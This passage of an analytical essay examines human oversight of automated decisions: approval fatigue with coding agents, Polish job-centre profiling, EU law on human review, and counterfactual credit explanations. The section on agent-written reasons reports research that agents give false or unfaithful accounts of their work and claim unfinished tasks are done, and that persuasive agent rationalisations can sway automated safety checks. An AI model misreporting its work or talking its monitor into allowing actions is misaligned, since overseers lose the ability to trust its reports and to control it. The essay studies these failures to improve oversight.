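1. The agent produces more plans, commands and text than a person can follow.
2. She approves by habit, because most requests are harmless and refusing them slows her down.
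3. She does less of the work herself, so she loses track of the project and gradually loses the skill to spot mistakes.
4. The company treats her approvals as a sign of success and uses them to train the next agent. Training then favours output that is easy to approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans.

The case for approval fatigue is fairly strong, and the fall from 17 to 5 per cent fits it. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker, because it comes partly from developers' own reports and from other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. A fall within one session is not evidence of what happens over a year. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility rather than something they have observed.

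They expect the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent acts while that person is still trying to follow it. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, since a tired person may not read them. Both answers seem right to me, but they apply most strongly to an agent that asks about everything.

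In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) respond to a similar worry by arguing that agents should ask people fewer and better questions. Low-risk actions would go ahead without approval, and high-risk ones would need it. The agent would clear up ambiguities while planning, when the developer is already thinking about what she wants. They compare this to browser security warnings, which most people ignored until researchers simplified the language and made warnings rarer.

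We can estimate when asking less would help. Suppose that the fall in the planted-command study came entirely from the number of prompts. A developer who gets a few prompts then stops 17 per cent of the dangerous commands she sees, and one who gets more than 50 stops 5 per cent. If *f* is the chance that a dangerous command is among the few that the agent asks about, asking less is better when

$$f \times 17\% > 5\%$$

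which means that *f* must be above about 29 per cent. A selection method as good as the company's automated check, which recognised 89 per cent of the planted commands, would easily pass. But the developer would still stop only about 15 per cent of them (0.89 × 17), while the check stops 89 per cent by blocking them without asking. A short list of questions is therefore no substitute for the check. It should cover decisions that the check can't make.

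Those decisions depend mostly on what the developer meant. In most of the real cases that Anthropic's check missed, it detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. The developer knows whether "clean up the samples" was meant to include the invoice folder. Wang and colleagues note more generally that no model, however capable, can supply information the user never gave it. The testers in the planted-command study had no plans of their own for the code, so the study couldn't measure this advantage. Its finding that people add almost nothing to the check may not hold for people who have such plans.

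Reducing the number of prompts isn't enough by itself. In another part of Yan's experiment, some participants set standing rules in advance (allow, ask or never) for categories of action such as spending money or deleting something. The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but about 60 per cent of the excessive actions went through, compared with 40 per cent when people were asked to approve each action. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and someone had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. The rules sorted actions by type, so people still had to notice which actions they had never requested.

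I would therefore divide the questions by what the developer can judge at each point. When presenting its plan, the agent should ask about the goal, anything ambiguous in the request, and what it must leave alone. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57 per cent of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. During the work, the agent should interrupt her for actions that she can't undo or that depart from the plan. An approved plan can't replace those prompts, because it doesn't guarantee what the agent will do. At the end, she should see the diff alongside a record of any effects the diff doesn't show. Only 20 per cent of the surveyed developers log or audit agents' actions.

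This doesn't fully answer Mitchell and colleagues, because a developer who gets two questions a day may be more alert to each one but have less practice at answering them. They suggest that reviewers regularly do some work without AI, take breaks and use the two-step workflow. They would also remove targets that reward speed. Deployers could occasionally plant known errors to see whether reviewers still catch them. This would give a company its own figures instead of a vendor's, but Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this testing is also a form of workplace surveillance.

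Products are moving towards fewer approval requests. In April 2026, Wang and colleagues reported that none of the 21 agent systems they examined relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. In August, Claude Code began using the automated check by default for individual and team subscribers, returning to manual approval only after the check repeatedly blocks actions. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other apps. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

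### Reasons written by the agent

The easiest way to add an explanation to a prompt is to let the agent write it. For the invoice folder, it might write, "These are old samples and are safe to delete." The explanation is short and clear, but it may be false or unfaithful.

Recent research cited by Mitchell and colleagues has found that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, and that its accounts of its work can hide failures. Among the reports Zhong and colleagues collected where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68 per cent and gave a false account in 11 per cent. In the survey of 203 developers, 41 per cent said they often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

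The designers of auto mode hid the agent's messages from the automated check because they were concerned that a persuasive rationalisation could lead it to allow a bad action. In their tests, the check did worse on real cases when it could read the agent's messages and command results. The agent's reasons may mislead a human reviewer too, as GPT-4's seem to have misled the screeners at MIT Solve.

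The computer should therefore report an action's effect, scope and reversibility wherever possible, because it can count the files and look for a backup without relying on the agent's account. To show any departure from the request, the prompt can quote the developer's own words next to the proposed action. Any reason the agent adds should be one the developer can check. For example, "These are old samples" is useful if the prompt also lets her open the folder.

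## Sorting job seekers: caseworkers with the power to override

Caseworkers in Polish job centres could refuse what their software proposed, but unlike a developer refusing a coding agent's command, they had to type a justification, which the ministry could check.

From 2014 to 2019, the software sorted unemployed people into three categories, called profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. Before that, caseworkers chose among broad groups defined in law, for example by age or length of unemployment, and critics called their choices arbitrary. The Ministry of Labour promised that a computer would make the choices objective and uniform.

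### Twenty-four questions

The sociologists Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, describe the procedure from inside the job centres. Together with the scoring rules, which the ministry at first kept secret, their account gives these steps:

1. The software filled in eight of 24 answers from the records, including age, sex and education.
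2. The caseworker interviewed the person and chose the other 16 answers from fixed lists.
3. The software scored the answers and added them up into two totals, one for the person's distance from the labour market and one for readiness to work.
4. It weighted the totals, compared the result with fixed cut-offs and proposed a profile.
5. The caseworker accepted the profile or changed it.

According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the first profile was for people who could find work fairly quickly, and the second received most of the resources. About 30 per cent of people were assigned to the third, which was for those with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction. Job centres offered this group very little.

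The fixed lists introduced errors before the software calculated anything. One question listed 22 possible obstacles to finding work, but not homelessness. When a homeless man struggled to find work because employers wanted an address, one caseworker ticked "too much competition". A faithful explanation of his profile would have cited competition, and a second reviewer would not have learned that he was homeless. He couldn't correct the answer because the ministry advised caseworkers to hide the lists from job seekers in case they gamed them.

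The cut-offs also had a hidden purpose, which was to control how many people fell into each profile. An internal ministry report shows that officials adjusted the formula to put about 20 per cent of people in the first profile, 60 in the second and 20 in the third. They later changed the target to 15, 70 and 15. A person's profile therefore depended partly on the ministry's targets. In *Are the algorithms misleading?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) also found that the data were unreliable and that the designers had misapplied a psychometric model. A caseworker who knew this would have had good reason to question a profile near a cut-off.

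### One change in 170

Ministry figures from the system's early period show that caseworkers changed 0.58 per cent of profiles, or about one in 170. Nearly half of the caseworkers had changed at least one. These figures are compatible because the average caseworker was responsible for 234 unemployed people, and at that rate would change one or two of their profiles. A later study by the same sociologists, *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (2022), put the share of corrections higher, but still below 4 per cent.

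Caseworkers had little time to form their own view. In December 2014, the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question. In 2015, 69 per cent of interviews took four minutes or less. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that caseworkers skipped some questions.

Caseworkers also had reasons not to change a profile they doubted. A message highlighted in green reminded them that the system registered every change. The Dutch data protection regulator's draft guidance, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), reports that a trainer who had helped design the tool warned staff not to correct profiles because the ministry would check. The ministry's handbook allowed a change if an unemployed person's attitude didn't match his answers, but that invited caseworkers to doubt the person rather than the software.

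The reform that introduced profiling also gave job centres with better employment results extra money, which they could pay out as bonuses. One manager told staff to choose the people most likely to succeed and called this "picking raisins". A caseworker who moved someone from the third profile to the second would have taken on more work and perhaps lowered her office's results.

Caseworkers sometimes chose answers that would produce the profile they wanted. This required no justification, triggered no warning and doesn't appear in the official figures. It didn't always help the unemployed person. Caseworkers sometimes dealt with homeless people by making sure they ended up in the third profile, whatever the score.

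### How the system ended

The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, asked for the scoring rules, and in 2016 an administrative court ruled they were public information. Poland's Supreme Audit Office then found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be assigned to the third profile. In the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted it changed.

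The Human Rights Commissioner took the case to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 (case K 53/16) that the system breached the constitution. The main ground was procedural, because the ministry had specified in a regulation which personal data the tool could use, when Parliament should have done so in a statute. The government decided to abolish the system by December 2019.

The ruling did not depend on whether caseworkers were good reviewers. Parliament could have met the main objection by listing the same data in a statute, without changing the five-minute interviews or the warning on the screen.

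### Reasons, time and authority

Caseworkers lacked reasons, time and authority, and an explanation can fully cure only the first.

The caseworker saw a proposed profile but not how the formula had produced it. If the screen had shown that a woman was two points from the second profile, mainly because she had not said she would commute, the caseworker could have asked her about commuting again. The woman might have said she would travel for a decent wage.

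When caseworkers are short of time, a brief explanation can help a little by pointing them to the answer most worth checking. A long one would take time away from the interview, and neither would give them time to ask the other 15 questions properly.

A caseworker may leave a profile she knows is wrong because changing it could get her into trouble. An explanation might make her justification for the change easier to write, but only her managers and the ministry can remove the risk to her.

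Most experiments on AI advice can't detect a lack of authority, because participants risk nothing by disagreeing with the AI. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) makes the related criticism that earlier research concentrated on the mental limitations that lead people to rely too much on automation. Her study of the Polish system identifies four other kinds of influence on reviewers: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

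In an experiment by the European Commission's research centre, 1,400 professionals reviewed hiring and lending advice from either a discriminatory system or one designed to be fair. They did not favour the fair system's advice, perhaps partly because they weren't given reasons for it. Both systems might recommend the same man for the same job, so reviewers can't tell from a single recommendation which one discriminates. Figures on how each system treats men and women would be more useful, though perhaps not to a reviewer who shares the unfair system's preferences.

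### What 95 per cent agreement means

Spanish police use a software tool to assess the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. An audit found that officers followed the tool in 95 per cent of cases. This rate could reflect automation bias or an accurate tool, since perfect reviewers would agree 95 per cent of the time with a tool that was right 95 per cent of the time.

We can calculate the least overreliance that a given agreement rate implies. If *g* is the share of outputs that reviewers accept and *a* is the share that are right, then whenever *g* is larger than *a*,

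$$\text{share of wrong outputs accepted} \geq \frac{g - a}{1 - a}$$

If the tool is right in 80 per cent of cases and officers accept 95 per cent of its results, they accept at least three quarters of its errors. If it is right in 95 per cent or more, the agreement rate alone doesn't show that they accept any errors.

Accuracy is hard to establish for a tool like this. If the police protect a woman because the tool rates her as high-risk, and nobody attacks her, the rating may have been wrong or the protection may have worked.

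The agreement rate is more damning in Poland, where caseworkers accepted over 99 per cent of profiles. Even if all their changes were right, they could have caught half of the software's errors only if it was wrong in no more than about 1.2 per cent of cases. Such a low error rate is hard to believe for a formula adjusted to meet quotas. Some caseworkers may have prevented errors by choosing different answers, but the agreement rate can't show how many.

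### What European law asks of a reviewer

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Whether this right applies therefore depends partly on the human reviewer's role in the decision.

If a person takes a meaningful part before the decision, it is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply, as Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) explains. The law also allows some fully automated decisions, for example when they are necessary for a contract. The person affected can then ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. (Her right to an explanation is a separate matter.)

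An organisation can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by having someone click "accept". European guidelines quoted by the Dutch regulator require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the competence and authority to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The Polish caseworkers' formal power to override the system would probably not have met this standard, although the GDPR only applied during the system's last year and a half.

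Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Developers must design them so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene or stop the system.

Article 26 also requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article mentions time, though "support" could include it. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues more generally that both laws fall short on the qualitative aspects of oversight.

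These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate. Even then, Article 14 might not cover a tool like the Polish one. The Act's definition of AI is not meant to include simple systems that only follow rules written by people, though the GDPR does not exclude them.

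### Two regulators on reasons, time and authority

The Dutch regulator published its final guidance in July 2025, after consulting on the March draft. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the final version still covers workload, authority to override and monitoring of override rates. In May 2026, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. Institutions can use it to assess themselves, but it is not a test of legal compliance. The table compares the checklist with the more detailed Dutch draft.

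| | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, March 2025 draft | EDPS, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Reviewers understand in general how the algorithm reaches its results and how often it errs. The screen could show which factors produced a score. | Reviewers get a plain-language summary of the system's logic or of the reasoning for each decision. Outputs carry confidence scores. |
| Time | No fixed minimum, because it depends on the decision. The organisation measures the time needed before launch and looks out for harmful targets. | A maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during oversight, and breaks after high-stakes or distressing decisions. |
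| Authority | Reviewers can overrule the algorithm in practice as well as on paper, without punishment for mistakes. | The job description states the power to override. Reviewers can halt the whole system without reprisal. |
| Planted test cases | Repeated "mystery shopping" with misleading data or outputs, to see if reviewers object. | Regular planted anomalies, if they harm neither the people affected nor reviewers' performance. The organisation records accuracy and speed. |

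Because the EDPS's item contains the word "or", an institution could satisfy it with a general summary of the system's logic. A Polish caseworker could not have learned from such a summary why this woman was in the third profile. The confidence scores could also do harm, as they seem to have done for DeepMind's raters when the AI's verdict was wrong.

The EDPS is more specific about time, and an auditor can easily check whether a workload limit exists. But even a limit of 60 interviews a day would meet that test. Timing reviewers before launch, as in the Dutch approach, would give an organisation a better basis for choosing the limit.

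On authority, the Dutch draft deals more directly with what went wrong in Poland. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) does list the belief that reviewers have the authority to decide among the flawed assumptions about oversight. But the Polish caseworkers were afraid to change individual profiles, and the checklist's protection from reprisal covers only reviewers who halt the whole system.

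Both regulators want organisations to track overrides. The Dutch regulator treats the override rate only as a starting point for investigation, and warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm. That risk is greatest when reviewers must justify only their disagreements, as in Poland. An organisation could reduce the risk by also asking reviewers to justify a random sample of the outputs they accept. The EDPS's advice to audit a sample of decisions with different outcomes would complement this.

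Planted cases could also help an organisation find out why its reviewers leave errors uncorrected. Suppose a job centre gives its caseworkers some profiles it knows are wrong. If the caseworkers catch more errors when they are given an explanation, they lacked reasons, and if they catch more when they are given ten extra minutes, they lacked time. Some may point out the error in a confidential interview but leave the profile unchanged in the system. A better explanation would not help them, because they already know what is wrong.

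## A refused phone contract: explaining an automated credit decision

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a contract costing 10 euros a month to a woman identified as CK in the court papers, because an automated credit assessment had rated her as too great a risk. She could only contest the assessment afterwards, whereas a Polish caseworker could change a profile before it took effect.

The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), a company that sells credit scores. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), CK asked for an explanation, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people who are subject to automated decisions to this information. D&B went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything beyond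 what it had already told her.

D&B had told CK little beyond her score and that certain socio-demographic data had been given "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this wasn't enough. D&B added nothing, yet the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done its duty. CK then sued the city.

The explanation also appeared to be false. The score D&B had shown CK indicated very good credit standing, but according to the profile behind the refusal, she could not be relied on to pay 10 euros a month. If she had used D&B's explanation to contest the refusal, she would have been arguing about the wrong score.

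The Vienna court asked an expert what D&B should disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value CK got for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert said D&B should also list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this. In 2022, the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR requires this much disclosure. The Court of Justice answered in February 2025, more than five years after the ruling that CK deserved a better explanation.

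The Court of Justice ruled in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision. *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that this applies if another company "draws strongly" on the score when it accepts or refuses a customer. The ruling had therefore already dealt with an objection D&B might have raised, that the phone operator had made the decision.

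### Neither the formula nor every step

The Court of Justice ruled that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that D&B actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easy to access, and it must allow her to tell which of her personal data D&B used.

Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to pass this test. But a company can't refuse to give any explanation because the calculation is complex. D&B also has to explain why the profile behind the refusal differed from the result it had given CK.

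The judges reached this reading partly by comparing translations of the GDPR. Where the English version says "meaningful", the Dutch word suggests usefulness, the Romanian relevance and the Spanish importance. The judges decided that these senses are complementary, so the information must be both understandable and useful. They inferred from the purpose of the right that the information should help people contest an automated decision, which nobody can properly do without understanding the reasons for the decision.

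The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. It left the Vienna court to decide whether this would be clear enough in CK's case. National courts therefore still have to decide what a company must tell a customer in each case.

### Did the right exist at all?

Before this judgment, scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argued that it contained no binding one. The GDPR mentions an "explanation of the decision" only in Recital 71, part of the preamble, which has no legal force of its own. They read the binding articles as requiring a general overview that a company could put in a privacy notice. The European Parliament had proposed a right to an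 explanation in the binding text, but the final version left it out.

Other scholars read the same articles differently. Malgieri and Comandé, for instance, argued in 2017 for a "right to legibility" of automated decisions.

The Court of Justice found that Article 15 gives "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. It used Recital 71 to help interpret the binding text. Wachter and colleagues had a reasonable argument from the drafting history, but under their reading people could contest a decision without having a right to learn what to contest. The judgment is closer to their view on the need for technical detail. They had argued that an explanation can be useful without revealing a system's internal workings, and they wanted companies to give one whether or not the law required it.

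### The smallest change that gives a yes

What they proposed was the counterfactual explanation, for example that an applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. To find such a statement, a computer searches for altered data that are as close as possible to the applicant's own but produce the wanted score:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,(f_w(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

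The terms mean:

- *x* is the applicant's actual data, and *x′* is the altered data that the computer is looking for.
- *f<sub>w</sub>*(*x′*) is the score that the system would give to the altered data. Its weights *w* stay as they were when it made the decision.
- *y′* is the wanted score. The squared difference is zero when the altered data reach it exactly.
- *d*(*x*, *x′*) is the distance between the actual and the altered data.
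- λ sets how much it matters to reach the wanted score. In practice, the computer raises λ step by step until the score is close enough.

The expression arg min means "the *x′* that makes the total smallest". To find it, the computer only has to run the system on altered data and compare the scores, although the search is faster if the computer can also calculate how small changes in the data affect the score.

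The result depends heavily on how we measure distance. Wachter and colleagues tried several measures on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average and their score on the law school admission test. With a simple measure that treated one point of grade average like one point on the test, the computer told a student with an average of 2.7 that he needed 8.4. American averages normally stop at about 4. The measure they recommend avoids this by dividing each change by how much people typically differ on that feature:

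$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

Here *k* runs over the features, such as income or age. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance between a person's value for a feature and the group's median. A one-point change therefore counts as small if people typically differ by ten points and large if they differ by half a point. Explanations found with this measure also tend to involve changes to few features, which keeps them short. The same student needed only a better test score.

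### Another year or a clean record

Suppose a phone company adds 2 points for every thousand euros of monthly income and 3 for every year at the applicant's address, then takes away 5 for every missed payment. Applicants pass with 10 points. One applicant earns 3,000 euros a month, has lived at her address for two years and has one missed payment on record, which gives her

$$2 \times 3 + 3 \times 2 - 5 \times 1 = 7$$

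The table shows three changes that would have let her pass. The distances are based on the assumption that applicants typically differ by 1,000 euros in income, four years at their address and half a missed payment.

| What would have been different | Score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| One more year at her address | 10 | 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 |
| 1,500 euros more income a month | 10 | 1.5 ÷ 1 = 1.5 |
| No missed payment | 12 | 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 |

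By this measure, the extra year is the smallest change. But the value of one half used for missed payments is arbitrary. If more than half of applicants have never missed a payment, the MAD is zero, and somebody has to choose a substitute to avoid dividing by zero. The formula also targets a score of exactly 10 and would treat 12 as off target, so the company would have to program it to accept any passing score.

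The explanations about the extra year and the missed payment are both true, but they lead the applicant to do different things. If she hears about the extra year, she will probably wait. If she hears about the missed payment, she may look it up and find that it belongs to the previous tenant, in which case she should get the phone today. A company that wants few complaints could tell her only about the extra year without saying anything false.

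Choosing between the counterfactuals therefore takes judgement about what she can change and what she might dispute. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several for this reason, and note that the smallest change isn't always the most helpful. The company should mention the missed payment, even though it comes last in the table, because it is the item most likely to be an error.

Counterfactuals are less reliable as advice. The calculation changes one feature and holds the rest fixed, but in practice changing one can change others. If the applicant raises her income to 4,500 euros by moving to another town for a job, her years at the address fall to zero and her score drops from 7 to 4. The company may also have changed its rule by the time she applies again. Wachter and colleagues suggest that the company could promise to accept anyone who meets the stated condition within a fixed period.

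### What the person re-examining the refusal needs

The applicant can ask for a human to intervene. This reviewer needs the authority and time to change the result, and more information than the applicant got. How she can use that information depends on how the company handles contested decisions, which the GDPR leaves open, according to Wachter and colleagues. She might decide afresh without the score, consider the score along with the applicant's objections, or correct the data and let the system decide again.

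If she decides entirely afresh, the old score's logic matters little. Otherwise, the counterfactuals tell her where to look first. Missing from them is most of what she needs to judge whether the refusal was a mistake:

- **The data used:** the values that the system held when it refused the applicant, and the score that the phone company received. In CK's case, a reviewer who had seen only the score in D&B's letter would have wondered why anyone had refused her.
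- **Their source:** who reported the missed payment, when, and how they matched it to this applicant. A record matched by address alone could easily belong to someone else.
- **The score's known errors:** how often people with similar scores pay their bills, and for which groups the score does worse.

The Court of Justice points out that a separate part of Article 15 lets people see their personal data and check its accuracy. This data includes any profile that a company has generated about them. The Court doesn't mention error rates in its judgment, but they can change what a reviewer should do.

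Suppose 6 in 100 people who score between 7 and 9 fail to pay. If the company refuses all of them, it turns away 94 people who would have paid in order to avoid 6 who wouldn't. A reviewer could sensibly accept an applicant with 7 points and a steady job for a contract at 10 euros a month, though the same figures might justify refusing a mortgage.

It is hard for a company to learn how many of the applicants it refused would have paid their bills, because it only sees payments from the people it accepted. With a contract at 10 euros a month, it could find out cheaply by accepting a random sample of applicants just below the pass mark and seeing how many pay.

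### Who gets to see the formula

D&B's strongest reason for saying so little was to protect its trade secret. Austrian law supported this by generally denying people access to their data if it would reveal a company's business secrets. The Court of Justice ruled that a country can't settle the conflict between access and secrecy in advance for every case.

A company that claims that information is secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court weighs the interests on both sides and decides whether the person may see all of it or only part, but the existence of a secret can't justify telling her nothing. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the year of scores that the expert wanted D&B to disclose.

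This arrangement gives the applicant a meaningful explanation and gives full transparency to somebody with the time and powers to use it. CK can't tell from a letter whether D&B weighted her data equally, but an authority with the formula could test the explanation's faithfulness by recalculating her score. This takes technical skill, as the Vienna court recognised when it appointed an expert.

Wachter and colleagues expected counterfactuals to ease the conflict, because a few of them reveal little about how a system works. That is probably true of a large neural network, but counterfactuals reveal more about a simple score. The applicant in the example would have just reached the pass mark with either one more year at the same address or 1,500 euros more income a month, so she can work out that the company gives the two equal weight. A few more counterfactuals would give her the whole formula.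 A company with a simple score may therefore have more reason to resist giving several counterfactuals, although its system is the easiest to explain.

### Passing the test without judging it

A counterfactual shows the applicant how to satisfy the rule, but she may want to know whether the rule is fair. In the invented score, giving three points for every year at the same address disadvantages young people and recent immigrants. She wouldn't learn this from any of the three explanations in the table. They could even make the rule seem reasonable, because waiting a year sounds like a small requirement.

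Wachter and colleagues concede the point. In their law school example, the data were known to produce bias against black students. The computer looked for changes that would give each of five students an average predicted grade. It changed only the test score for the three white students, but for both black students it raised the test score and changed their race to white. A white student who read his explanation would have had no reason to suspect that race affected the prediction.

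A counterfactual that changes someone's race or sex is evidence that the system treats people differently because of it, but not proof of illegal discrimination, since there may be a lawful justification. Race or sex may still have affected the decision even if the counterfactual doesn't change them. The Finnish man who was refused credit learned from an investigation that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman. A program searching for the smallest change that would reverse the decision might have mentioned only his address.

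CK may have had the same kind of complaint. The expert gave date of birth, address and sex as examples of the data behind her score. She can't do anything about her age or sex, so a counterfactual based on them would be useless as advice but could give her strong grounds to contest the refusal. A company should therefore test what happens when it changes these characteristics, even if they are not part of the smallest change that would reverse the decision.

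That still wouldn't catch a rule that indirectly disadvantages a group, such as the points for years at an address. To find such a rule, somebody has to compare refusals and errors across thousands of applicants. Wachter and colleagues agree that large-scale statistics are the best tool for this, and doubt that any explanation of a single decision can do it. A regulator can demand these statistics, and the person re-examining a refusal should have access to them.

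### The separate right in the AI Act

If an employee of the phone company had seriously weighed CK's score against other evidence before refusing her, the decision would not have been solely automated, and she might have had no right to an explanation under Article 15. The EU AI Act includes a right that could cover a case like that.

Under the current text of *Article 86* on the AI Act Service Desk, a person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act and have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. According to a recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, systems that assess people's creditworthiness should count as high-risk.

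The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system. In a case like CK's, that would presumably be the phone operator, which may know the score but not the reasons for it, and would then have to get them from the company that sold the score. A simple points formula might also fall outside the Act, as the Polish profiling tool might have.

Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An opinion piece from the research programme AlgoSoc, written shortly before the Act's adoption, argued that the Article could still be useful even if the GDPR already contains a right to explanation. The Court has now confirmed the GDPR right, so Article 86 probably matters mainly for decisions in which a person took a real part. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), wants these explanations to be good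 enough for people to challenge the decision. Article 86 doesn't set that standard, but courts could borrow it from CK's case.

It is unclear whether anyone can use the Article 86 right to an explanation yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the Act applies from 2 August 2026, with exceptions that don't include the chapter containing Article 86. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that this summer's amendment leaves the dates of other duties unchanged. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the postponement to 2 December 2027 also covers the rules for classifying the listed systems as high-risk. Until then, a company could argue that no system is legally high-risk and that it owes nobody an explanation. An applicant refused by a fully automated score can already rely on the GDPR, though.
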